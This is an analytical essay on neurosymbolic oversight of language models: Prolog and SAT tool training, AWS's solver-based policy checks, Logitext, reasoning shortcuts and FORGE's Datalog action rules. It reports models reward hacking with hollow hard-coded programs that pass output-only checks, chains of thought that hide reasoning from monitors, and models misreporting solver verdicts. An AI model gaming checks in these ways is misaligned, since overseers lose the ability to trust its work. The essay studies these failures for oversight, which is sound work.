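A solver's deductions are as sound at step 17 as at step 1. Its scores fall on longer problems because the model has more to translate, and more chances to define a relation twice or apply a rule to the wrong things. When a model reasons in prose, the deductions themselves go wrong. Four language models judged 169 of GPT-5's failures and attributed 76% to faulty reasoning and 18% to invented facts. The table probably overstates how well the solver works, because the problems began as logical formulas and may be easier than most to turn back into logic.

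The gap on hard problems can be much wider when models can repair their programs. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) used answer set programming, a relative of Datalog, and raised average accuracy on a set of difficult puzzles from 51.3% to 78.0%.

Small models often can't translate problems into formulas well enough to benefit from a solver. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% on ProofWriter when it reasoned in prose and 45.0% when it used the solver. The smallest DeepSeek models were instructed to write formulas but tried to solve the problems in prose. Training might correct this, but a model trained to produce Prolog may still do its reasoning outside the Prolog code.

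### Prompts, rewards and measures

In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,750 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each answer consists of reasoning in English followed by a Prolog program whose `solve` rule gives the final number.

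Preparing the data helped oversight slightly before any training began, by exposing mistakes in the official answers. The results of running an existing set of Prolog solutions to 7,473 problems differed from the official answers on 15 problems. The official answer was wrong in 14 of those cases, and the Prolog solution was wrong in the other.

They tried four prompts:

- **Base** supplies a template with a single rule, which sets X to the final number.
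- **Struct** asks for numbered reasoning steps, and for a program that defines constants or intermediate values if it needs them.
- **Declare** requires a named fact for every number in the problem, such as `bags_per_trip(james, 10)`, and forbids writing those numbers directly into `solve`.
- **Reflect** is Struct with an added instruction to review the reasoning before writing the program.

They combined each prompt with three scoring schemes. The basic scheme gives 2 points for the right number, 1 for a wrong number and half a point for a program that runs without producing a number. It adds smaller amounts for correct layout and for features typical of Prolog. The similarity scheme also rewards programs whose text and relation names resemble those of a reference program.

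The structure scheme adds a reward for the program's form. It gives 0.25 points for each relation other than `solve`, up to 0.75, and 0.30 for each arithmetic constraint, up to 0.90. If `solve` simply sets the answer to a number, the program keeps a fifth of these points. During training, the weight on the right answer rises from 15% to 45% of the total, and the weight on structure rises from 15% to 25%.

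Mellgren and colleagues tested the trained models on 375 other problems. They measured accuracy and "structural validity", the share of programs with at least one relation other than `solve` and at least one arithmetic constraint. The model had one try in some runs and up to 20 in others. With multiple tries, it stopped at the first program that returned any number, right or wrong, so the extra tries could not reveal the correct answer.

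### A hollow program and a full one

The most accurate setting combined the Struct prompt, the basic scheme and repeated tries. It solved 337 of the 375 problems (89.87%), but only six of its programs (1.60%) passed the test for structure.

In one problem, Louise needs 60 cakes and has already baked half of them. Today she bakes half of the remaining cakes, and tomorrow a third of what is then left. The model works through this in English: 30 cakes remain, then 15, then 10. Apart from a line that loads an arithmetic library, its program is

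```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

Prolog derives the answer 10 because the model wrote that answer into the program. The derivation is valid, but it would be just as valid if the model had miscalculated and written 12. Similarly, someone could get Lean to accept a proof by adding the conclusion as an axiom. The only reasoning worth checking is in the English text, which is no more guaranteed to be correct than any other chain of thought.

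Under the Declare prompt, also with the basic scheme, the model wrote a full program. Walter works five days a week, four hours a day, for $5 an hour, and sets aside three quarters of the money for school. With shorter names for its relations and variables, the program is

```
days(Walter, 5).
hours(Walter, 4).
wage(Walter, 5).
share(Walter, 3/4).

solve(School) :-
    days(Walter, D),
    hours(Walter, H),
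    wage(Walter, W),
    share(Walter, S),
    { School = S * (D * H * W) }.
```

The answer is $75. A reader can check each fact against the problem and the last line against common sense. Unlike the program about Louise, which has no facts to change, this one also lets a reader change a fact and run it again. With five hours a day, it gives $93.75.

The full program also contains a mistake that a reader who knows Prolog can find. "Walter" begins with a capital letter, so Prolog treats it as a variable, and the first fact means that everybody works five days a week. The mistake doesn't change the answer while Walter is the only worker. If somebody added the fact that Ana earns $8 an hour, the program would return $120 as a second answer.

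### Why the model wrote hollow programs

Under the basic scheme, the one-line program about Louise earns the full 2 points for its answer. A program that derived the 10 from the 60 would earn the same 2 points, and each extra rule could introduce a mistake. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The reward was supposed to encourage symbolic reasoning but checked only whether the number was right.

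That fairly describes what happened with Struct, but some of their other instructions strongly encouraged hollow programs. The Base template has `solve` set X to the "final numeric answer", and the model followed it. In other experiments, Mellgren and colleagues let the model run its program and revise it. Whenever a program failed, the model received a template that again set X to a final number. In one log, the model begins with separate rules for counting dogs, cats and bunnies. After the program fails and the model receives the template, it replaces those rules with a single expression.

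### Does structure cost accuracy?

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that accuracy and auditability trade off against each other, and that anyone using such a system in medicine or law must choose between them. Their own results are less discouraging. These are the most relevant settings, all with repeated tries:

| Prompt | Reward scheme | Accuracy, % | Structure, % | Similarity to reference, % |
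|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struct | basic | 89.87 | 1.60 | 8.27 |
| Struct | structure | 83.73 | 89.60 | 40.00 |
| Reflect | basic | 88.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |
| Reflect | structure | 87.73 | 91.47 | 26.13 |
| Declare | basic | 66.93 | 94.67 | 59.73 |
| Declare | similarity | 73.60 | 92.53 | 62.13 |
| Declare | structure | 62.40 | 90.40 | 62.67 |

With Reflect, rewarding structure raised the number of structured programs from 5 to 343 out of 375 and lowered the number of right answers from 332 to 329, a drop that could easily be chance. With Struct, the same change lowered the number of right answers by 23, a real loss but a modest one given that the share of structured programs rose from almost none to nearly 90%.

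The evidence for a steep trade-off between accuracy and structure comes mainly from Declare, which had low accuracy under every scheme. Its prompt required structure, so its programs were structured even under the basic scheme, which gives no points for it. Rewarding structure therefore can't explain the low accuracy. The more likely cause is that a small model had to name and look up every number.

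Mellgren and colleagues also write that the structure scheme raised Declare's structure from 49.60% to 94.67%. But in their table, both figures come from the basic scheme, the first with one try and the second with repeated tries. The structure scheme gave slightly lower figures in both cases.

Two details support the trade-off. With a single try, rewarding structure cut Struct's accuracy from 85.33% to 64.27%, so repeated tries had hidden much of the loss. Reflect lost only 2.4 points even with a single try, but its structured programs resembled the reference programs much less than Declare's did, which leaves open what they contained. It is also unclear how much of the difference between prompts is due to chance, because Mellgren and colleagues kept the random seed fixed and did not report how much results vary between training runs.

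### What the structure test counts

The test for structure looks at a program's form. Here is another program for Louise's cakes:

```
answer(10).
solve(C) :- answer(A), { C = A }.
```

The program passes because it has one relation besides `solve` and one arithmetic constraint. It would also escape the penalty for setting the answer to a number inside `solve`, but it contains no more real reasoning than the original. Rewarding structure encourages a model to write programs like this, and the 91.47% figure does not show how often it did. Warren complained that KL1 gave no declarative view of the problem, and this program gives none either, although it is valid Prolog.

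The test also rejects some programs that are easy to check. After the model collapsed its rules about pets, its program read `X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)`. A reader can see that a quarter of the 36 pets are dogs, half are cats and the rest are bunnies. The program fails the test because it defines no relation besides `solve`.

An overseer needs a program in which mistakes are visible. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) prints one that GPT-4o wrote. In the problem, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, Daisy has $50 more than Samantha, and the three have $400 together. To find Carmen's share, the program calculates (400 − (25 + 50)) / 3, which is about 108. But Daisy has $75 more than Carmen, so the extra amounts total $100 and Carmen has $100. A reader who compares the formula with the problem can find the missing 25. If the model had written only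 `X = 108.33`, the reader would have had to solve the problem themselves. Mellgren and colleagues did not ask anyone to look for mistakes in their programs, so "auditable" describes only how the programs look.

### Larger models and harder problems

Results from a 3-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic are a weak basis for a general claim. The model could already do most of the sums in prose, so Prolog could add little. On the official GSM8K test, the Prolog-trained model reached at most 80.21%, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 91.6% without Prolog. Mellgren and colleagues also tested their model on multiple-choice questions in science, law and other subjects, but those programs were designed only to output the number of the chosen option and contained none of the reasoning. On a problem that takes fifteen steps, a model that reasons in prose and uses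 the program only to print the result should lose accuracy, and a program that does the whole calculation should help.

In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) found no trade-off on harder problems. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no puzzles that other researchers had generated from logical formulas. The model wrote its own formula for a solver and earned an extra point if the formula was logically equivalent to the original. A solver checked the equivalence, much as Vernie and Grabmair compared translations of EU law. With the extra point, the model answered 97.2% of the puzzles correctly and 94.0% of its formulas were equivalent. Without it, the figures were 91.2% and 80.6%.

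Without the extra point, the model also sometimes only loaded the solver and printed a message saying so, which earned it the small reward for a program that ran. Accuracy exceeded equivalence by 10.6 percentage points, so at least one answer in ten was right without a correct formula.

Sun and Meel based their reward on a formula's meaning, while Mellgren and colleagues based theirs on a program's appearance. That probably explains much of the difference in their results, although the models and tasks differed too. The better reward, based on meaning, requires the correct formula in advance, which generated puzzles come with but statutes and contracts do not.

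Large models do some of the same things without being trained to write such programs. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, to write programs for scheduling, planning and logic puzzles. They told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of 2,000 attempts, the model did at least some of it in its chain of thought.

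Usually this was wasted effort, because the program then worked out the answer again. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, about 9%, used the answer the model had already found. In 47 of them, the model had written the whole answer into the program. In another 88, it wrote in part of the answer, such as the order in which to visit friends around a city. The remaining 28 searched properly, but in an order that led to the answer the model already had.

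Tests that check only the output can't detect hard-coding when the model's own answer is right, and all 26 hard-coded programs with a correct answer passed. When the model's own answer was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs gave a correct result, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. Even the independent programs often failed in the same way as the prose, presumably because the model had misread the problem before writing either one.

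Hollow programs were fairly rare here, and 40 of the 47 hard-coded ones came from one model on one task. Warnings in the prompt removed nearly all of those 40, but reduced the solving in prose by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced each value in the scheduling problems with a name such as `T1` or `Person2`, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This reduced the solving in the chain of thought by 97% without lowering accuracy.

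For the Louise problem, this would mean telling the model that she needs `N` cakes. The model could not write `C = 10`, because it would never have seen the 60. This is stronger protection than a test for structure, which only penalises hard-coded answers. It works only if the values separate cleanly from the rest of the problem, and the model could still write the wrong formula for `N`.

### Reading the chain of thought instead

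If the program is hollow, an overseer has to rely on the chain of thought. That may be enough for a problem like Louise's, because if every step in the English text is correct, the answer is too, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

People do miss errors in prose, though. One puzzle in the comparison by Wang and colleagues asks for the order of five vehicles by age. Claude Sonnet 4 copies out the clue that the limousine is older than the sedan, then misreads it as saying the limousine is newer, and concludes that the hatchback is the second-oldest. The clues put the limousine second. The misreading is visible in the model's answer, and the paper points it out but still lists the hatchback as the correct answer. A solver given the four clues would have found only one possible order.

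The harder question is whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. This matters when a reader can't check every step or wants to know what the model was trying to do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate chains of thought on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Several leading models did well on both measures, but so could a justification that a model wrote after settling on its answer. Amonkar and colleagues cite experiments in which models left out hints that had influenced them, or kept their answer after researchers had cut short or corrupted the reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) also found that chains of thought are not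 always faithful.

An unfaithful chain of thought can still reveal a lot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends using such monitoring alongside other safety methods but warns that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

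Evidence from late 2026 suggests they were right. In September, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better basic training can do more without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects both trends to make future models harder to monitor. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported similar signs from the British government's tests of unreleased models.

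The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitoring in three models whose chains of thought had become less useful. As with models trained to write Prolog, the result depends largely on what the training rewards.

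As Jurayj and colleagues argued about tax, a full program avoids the problem of faithfulness for the calculation, because the steps in the program are the ones that produce the answer. This will matter more if models come to reason less in visible text. But a program doesn't show why the model wrote it as it did. If a model translates a contract into a program and leaves out a clause, the program looks the same whether the model overlooked the clause or dropped it on purpose. The model's chain of thought might show which happened.

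A program and the chain of thought before it are also useful together. Amonkar and colleagues compared the two to identify programs that merely followed an earlier answer. A program that tries friends in a particular order can look like a real search until a reader sees in the chain of thought that the model had already chosen that order. They could make this comparison only for models whose reasoning they could read in full, so they left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, whose developers give outside users at most a summary of it.

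## Checking a model's answers against a written policy with a solver

A solver can also check an answer that a language model has already given. For example, it can check whether a customer-service chatbot's statements about refunds agree with the company's refund policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells this kind of check as Automated Reasoning checks. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), who built it, describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

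### Implied, contradicted or undetermined

The main example is the admission policy of a park. The regular fee is $50, and in the low season it is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of their fee with credits worth $1 each, which they buy in blocks of five for $3. Using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

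A language model turns each sentence into a constraint. The one about the low season becomes

```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

where `=>` means "if … then" and each operator comes before the things it applies to. A senior visiting in the low season starts from a fee of $37.50 and has four options:

| Credits bought | Fee after discount and processing | Cost of credits | Rest of fee, in cash | Total with tax |
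|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $32.50 | $0 | $32.50 | $35.75 |
| 5 | $38.125 | $3 | $33.125 | $39.74 |
| 10 | $38.125 | $6 | $28.125 | $37.54 |
| 15 | $38.125 | $9 | $23.125 | $35.34 |

Twenty credits would cover more than half of the fee, which the policy forbids.

The solver tests an answer the same way it tested the contract statements. It takes the policy and the facts in the question as given, then looks for a case in which the answer is true and a case in which the answer is false.

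| Chatbot's answer to the senior | A case where it is true | A case where it is false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$40 is enough" | any option | none | implied |
| "$30 is enough" | none | any option | contradicted |
| "$35.40 is not enough" | no credits | 15 credits | undetermined |

Bayless and colleagues use the last of these answers. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged it correct. Both considered credits but dismissed them because credits reduce the discount, and neither did the arithmetic. The solver returns the case with 15 credits as a counterexample.

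The verdict still depends on how the model translated the question and the policy. A visitor who asks whether they can get in presumably wants to know whether any option is affordable, so "no" is wrong. The solver reports that answer as undetermined because the translation treats the number of credits as an unknown fact rather than the visitor's choice. The counterexample also assumes that the tax applies to the $32.125 the visitor spends, but only the park can settle whether that is what "the final expense" means. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125, the total would be $35.94, no option would cost $35.40 or less, and the chatbot would be right.

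### Translating the policy once and each answer three times

The service translates the policy in advance. A language model splits the document into passages and writes variables and rules for each, and software then merges variables with similar descriptions. People can review the result before using it. A program flags contradictory rules and unused variables, and reviewers who don't know the formal notation can read each rule in English generated from templates, as MYCIN's users did. The solver can also produce test cases directly from the rules. If an expert disagrees with one, the rules must be wrong, because no question was translated to produce it.

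Whenever the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. The solver compares the translations by what they imply, so differences in wording don't matter. The confidence score of a translated claim is the share of the three translations that imply it. If two models translate the park answer as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the majority version scores 2/3. By default the service requires a score of 3/3. If the score is lower, it returns "translation ambiguous", with two conflicting translations and a case that fits only one of them.

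Repeated translation catches unstable readings but misses a misreading that all three models share. Vernie and Grabmair's comparison of nine versions of EU law has the same weakness. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett instead translate a formula back into English, translate that English into logic again, and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. They treat agreement as evidence that a formalization is faithful, not as proof, because a mistake can persist through both translations.

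Besides "translation ambiguous", the service has two other results that decline to judge, one for text that is too long and one for text that the policy's variables cannot express. A further verdict, "impossible", means that the premises contradict the policy or the policy contradicts itself. The service tests for this before it tests the answer because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so any answer would otherwise count as implied.

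### What "99% soundness" leaves out

The paper's main result is that the service exceeds 99% soundness, defined as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. This is a weaker property than soundness in logic. In a later version of the paper with the same title, An, Bayless and colleagues tested 563 pairs of questions and answers three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Ten of these decisions were wrong approvals, so the service's soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

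The soundness figure falls only when the service approves a wrong answer, so a check that approved nothing would score 100%. The figure also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If one in a hundred of its answers were wrong, a check that approved everything would score 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report that the service approved 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. The 2025 version had similar results, with 99.2% soundness and approval for 15.6% of correct answers.

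| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Incorrect answers approved, of 558 | "Soundness", % | Approvals that were wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2 | 6.8 |
| The same, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4 | 7.8 |
| Language model as judge, three runs agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2 | 7.6 |
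| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9 | 1.3 |

The service withheld approval in 1,510 of the 1,689 decisions, or 89%. The published results do not separate answers it rejected from those it declined to judge. Of the 1,510 unapproved answers, 962, or 64%, were correct. Since 67% of all the answers in the test were correct, a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a lack of approval. Approval was much more informative, but about one approved answer in 18 was still wrong.

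An and colleagues chose their measure because their customers are companies whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, and these companies reasonably want to know how often requests end in a wrong approval. But a person who has just received an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, which is 5.6% of the time.

With a single translation, the service did no better than a language model acting as judge. The improvement came from requiring three translations to agree, which removed 17 of 27 wrong approvals but also nearly half of the right ones. LINC, one of the systems from 2023, beat the service on the main measure by approving even less. It failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the decisions. The gap between 5.6% and 7.6% could also be due to chance, especially because the 1,689 decisions involve only 563 different pairs.

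The test may not represent real use well. An and colleagues made most of the incorrect answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or changing a yes to a no, and they note that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistakes. But nobody had reviewed the formal policies, and review can help a lot.

### An airline's refund rules

Both versions of the paper include a case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy denies a refund to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The language model turned both passages into rules without exceptions. When somebody tested the correct answer that a passenger denied boarding can get a refund, the service returned "impossible" and listed the two rules that conflict:

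```
flight operated and passenger did not travel  →  no refund
passenger was denied boarding                 →  refund
```

This improves oversight because each rule looks like a fair translation of its own passage, so a reviewer who compared them with the text one at a time could easily have approved both. The review also exposed gaps in the policy, which offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one.

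Reviewing the rules took several person-hours. Before the review, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 incorrect ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 correct answers and no incorrect ones. With only 18 incorrect answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also held back only about a third of the tests while revising the rules. Such a review may not be practical for long documents. Bayless and colleagues ran the translation on a 274-page document, which produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

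The service's findings can also help the chatbot improve an answer. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a policy that grants parental leave to employees who have worked for at least a year and have submitted a form. If the chatbot tells someone with two years' service that they qualify, the verdict is undetermined, because the answer doesn't mention the form. The chatbot can then add the missing condition. An and colleagues found that three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses. Revision helped less when answers were ambiguous or untranslatable, because the rules usually needed fixing.

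Revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. An and colleagues tested this on 14 questions that the source documents do not answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service approved an answer to one of them. Four checks that used only language models each approved answers to between 9 and 14. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it is better evidence for using a solver than the 99% figure.

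Approval covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might approve the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the translation drops the word "fake". The service only returns findings, so the company's own software must decide whether to send the answer. Other systems use rules to block an action outright.

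### Leaving the vague clauses in English

Some clauses, such as the "good character" condition in the British Nationality Act, cannot be translated into constraints. Logitext, presented in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to judge such clauses and the solver Z3 to handle the logic that connects them.

One of their examples is a policy on disruptive messages. A person marks the clauses in the text and writes down how they fit together:

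```
C1  the message is addressed at a group
C2  nationality, race, gender or a similar trait defines the group
C3  it contains bias, such as stereotyping
C4  it relates to violence
C5  it relates to genocide

disruptive = C1 and C2 and (C3 or C4 or C5)
```

For the message "Americans love ice cream", C1 and C2 are true, and C4 and C5 are plainly false. The result therefore depends on whether the message is a stereotype. If the model decides that it is, the solver will correctly deduce from that judgment that a harmless remark is disruptive. But a moderator can see which judgment led to the result and overrule it.

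Oh and colleagues used 15 tasks: five moderation policies with 6 to 22 clauses each, five legal tasks, and five tasks based on short instructions, such as detecting abusive language. The classification experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Logitext did better than ordinary prompting on the moderation policies, but the test had only 12 messages per policy. They later repeated the other ten tasks with 50 or 100 examples each, and Logitext did better than ordinary prompting on seven, but its losses were larger than its gains. It scored 83% against 76% on whether a dispute belongs in a US federal court, but only 33% against 72% on a task about companies' supply chain disclosures. Across the ten tasks, Logitext averaged 61.7% and ordinary prompting 64.4%. A third method, in which the model had to write the whole task as code for the solver, averaged 40.3%. Leaving vague clauses in English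 therefore worked much better than forcing them into logic, but this experiment does not show that it works better than asking the model directly.

Oh and colleagues found two main causes of Logitext's errors. Sometimes the model misjudged a clause but got the right answer when it considered the whole text. In other cases, the person marking up the text had treated a list of examples as a list of requirements, so the logic was wrong.

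They also ran each message in a set through the policy on disruptive messages 100 times, using a small model. For a given message, the model nearly always judged a clause the same way every time, whether right or wrong, so a majority vote would have fixed little. But the model misjudged some clauses, such as the one about gender, in message after message, and a person who notices this can reword the clause. This resembles algorithmic debugging, because the reviewer traces a wrong result to a specific false judgment, which they can't do from a bare answer of "disruptive".

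Logitext has a clearer advantage when someone wants to test a policy before using it. A moderator might ask for one example of every kind of message the policy bans. If C1 and C2 hold, at least one of C3, C4 and C5 must hold too, which allows 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations. Longer policies allow far more, and GPT-5 alone missed over 99% of the combinations the solver could list. In Logitext, the solver picks a combination and the language model writes a message to match. The model checks the message against each clause and rewrites it if it doesn't match. If the message still doesn't match after several attempts, the solver picks another combination. The solver guarantees that each combination fits the policy's logic, but whether the message matches the combination depends on the model's judgment.

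A model's judgments can also contradict each other. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) ask a model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. For "America was discovered in 1492", the model could do neither, because the answer depends on whether the people already living there and the Norse count as discoverers. If the model both verifies and refutes a statement, the paper's logic keeps the contradiction from implying every other statement. They prove that reasoning in this logic remains sound, but the model's judgments can still be false.

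### Rules satisfied by the wrong meanings

A reader can tell from a name such as `isLowSeason` what the variable should mean, but a solver treats the name as an arbitrary label. If a neural network learns to connect such labels with images, and training checks only whether the final result is right, the network may satisfy every rule even though it has given the labels the wrong meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut.

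Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example. A network has to learn to read the handwritten digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. Nobody tells it which digit an image shows. It learns only that a 0 and a 3 add up to 3, and that a 1 and a 2 add up to 3. If r(1) stands for the number the network reads when it sees a handwritten 1, the rules are

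r(0) + r(3) = 3 and r(1) + r(2) = 3

Suppose each digit gets a different reading. One pair of digits must then have the readings 0 and 3, and the other pair 1 and 2. There are two ways to assign these readings to the pairs and two possible orders within each pair, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets of readings satisfy both rules. Here are three of them:

| Handwritten digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
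| Intended readings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A shortcut | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Another shortcut | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

A network that has learned the first shortcut gets every training sum right, but given 1 + 1, it reads 2 + 2 and answers 4. Labeling one image as a 1 eliminates six of the eight sets, and also labeling a 0 leaves only the intended one.

More varied training data can also solve the problem. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) points out that no such shortcuts exist if the training data include all pairs of digits. For example, two 1s can add up to 2 only if the network reads each as 1. Shortcuts return when the data include fewer sums. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) discusses a standard test with only four: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network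 can satisfy all four by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Three sets of readings fit these sums, and only one is right. Requiring a different reading for each digit removes both wrong sets here, but in the example with eight sets, all eight already meet that requirement, so it removes none of the seven wrong ones.

Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that checks, before any training, whether a set of rules allows only the intended readings. If it finds unintended ones, it adds constraints until none remain. They also proved that the check is coNP-complete, so almost certainly no method can do it quickly in every case.

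Shortcuts can be dangerous outside arithmetic. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network may learn to output a red light for either one. The car then stops whenever it should, so testing its decisions does not reveal that its explanation for stopping is sometimes false. Suppose somebody adds a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency with a person in the road, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, and the car drives on. A formal proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true would still hold. The proof does not cover what the symbol refers to, which is part of the trusted base.

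### Reporting the verdict

Even if the symbols mean what they should and the solver's verdict is correct, a language model can misreport that verdict to the user. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, found that a model can report the opposite of a verdict the solver has certified, because the certificate doesn't cover the sentence the model writes about the verdict. Ordinary software should therefore compute the reported answer from the verdict, which takes only a few lines of code for a yes-or-no question.

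A policy check makes this fairly simple, because the answer is written before the solver checks it. If the verdict is "implied", the company's software can send the customer the exact text the service checked. If another model first shortens the text or makes it friendlier, the approval no longer applies, and the service has to check the new version. If the verdict is "undetermined", a template can present the solver's counterexample. The senior at the park would then read that the total with 15 credits is $35.34, so $35.40 is enough.

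## Datalog rules that decide what an agent may do

Amazon's service checks what a chatbot writes and leaves the company's software to act on the result. Many language models now work as agents that also send emails, change bookings and run programs, and nobody can take back a sent email. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Before an action takes effect, FORGE checks it against a set of Datalog rules and either allows or blocks it.

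FORGE checks an agent's actions without reading its chain of thought or relying on the agent to understand or obey the rules. It therefore works just as well on a model that reasons without writing anything down, but it cannot distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate violation.

### The record behind a verdict

An action's name is rarely enough to determine whether the action is acceptable. Emailing public information to a supplier is harmless, but the same email may be a serious breach if it contains a confidential file. FORGE therefore records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. A tool's result depends on the call that requested it, and a language model's message depends on everything in the conversation that the model received. If two agents work in parallel and neither sees the other's output, their events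 stay unconnected, even though an ordinary log would list one before the other.

When the agent attempts an action, FORGE turns this record into Datalog facts. It adds facts about the action, such as the recipient of an email, and about the person the agent is working for, whose credentials FORGE verifies itself. The company supplies further facts, such as which files are confidential. FORGE evaluates the rules only once the record includes every event the action depends on.

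Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary:

```
e1  the employee makes the request
e2  the agent opens the supplier's document
e3  the file system returns its text          from outside
e4  the agent opens an internal price list
e5  the file system returns the prices        confidential
e6  the agent tries to email the supplier
```

One of Palumbo and colleagues' policies has five rules. In the notation of the kitchen program, they are

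```
1  tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
2  tainted(E) :- depends(E, F), tainted(F).
3  secret(E)  :- sensitive(E).
4  secret(E)  :- depends(E, F), secret(F).
5  deny(A)    :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

An event is tainted if text from outside the company may have influenced it, and secret if it may carry confidential data. Rule 5 blocks an email to an outsider if it is both tainted and secret. An employee can still have the agent send a confidential contract to a client, as long as no outside text has influenced the agent.

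Rules 2 and 4 are recursive, which means that they define a label partly in terms of itself. This lets a label travel through any number of steps. To keep the example short, let each event depend only on the one before it. The evaluation then runs as follows:

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | `untrusted(e3)`, `sensitive(e5)`, `external_send(e6)` and the five dependencies |
| 2 | `tainted(e3)`, `secret(e5)` |
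| 3 | `tainted(e4)`, `secret(e6)` |
| 4 | `tainted(e5)` |
| 5 | `tainted(e6)` |
| 6 | `deny(e6)` |
| 7 | none |

The seventh round adds nothing, so the 15 facts are the least fixed point, and FORGE blocks the email. A reviewer who wants to know why can read the derivation:

```
deny(e6)                                rule 5
├── external_send(e6)                   recorded
├── tainted(e6)                         rule 2
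│   ├── depends(e6, e5)                 recorded
│   └── tainted(e5)                     rule 2
│       ├── depends(e5, e4)             recorded
│       └── tainted(e4)                 rule 2
│           ├── depends(e4, e3)         recorded
│           └── tainted(e3)             rule 1
│               └── untrusted(e3)       recorded
└── secret(e6)                          rule 4
    ├── depends(e6, e5)                 recorded
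    └── secret(e5)                      rule 3
        └── sensitive(e5)               recorded
```

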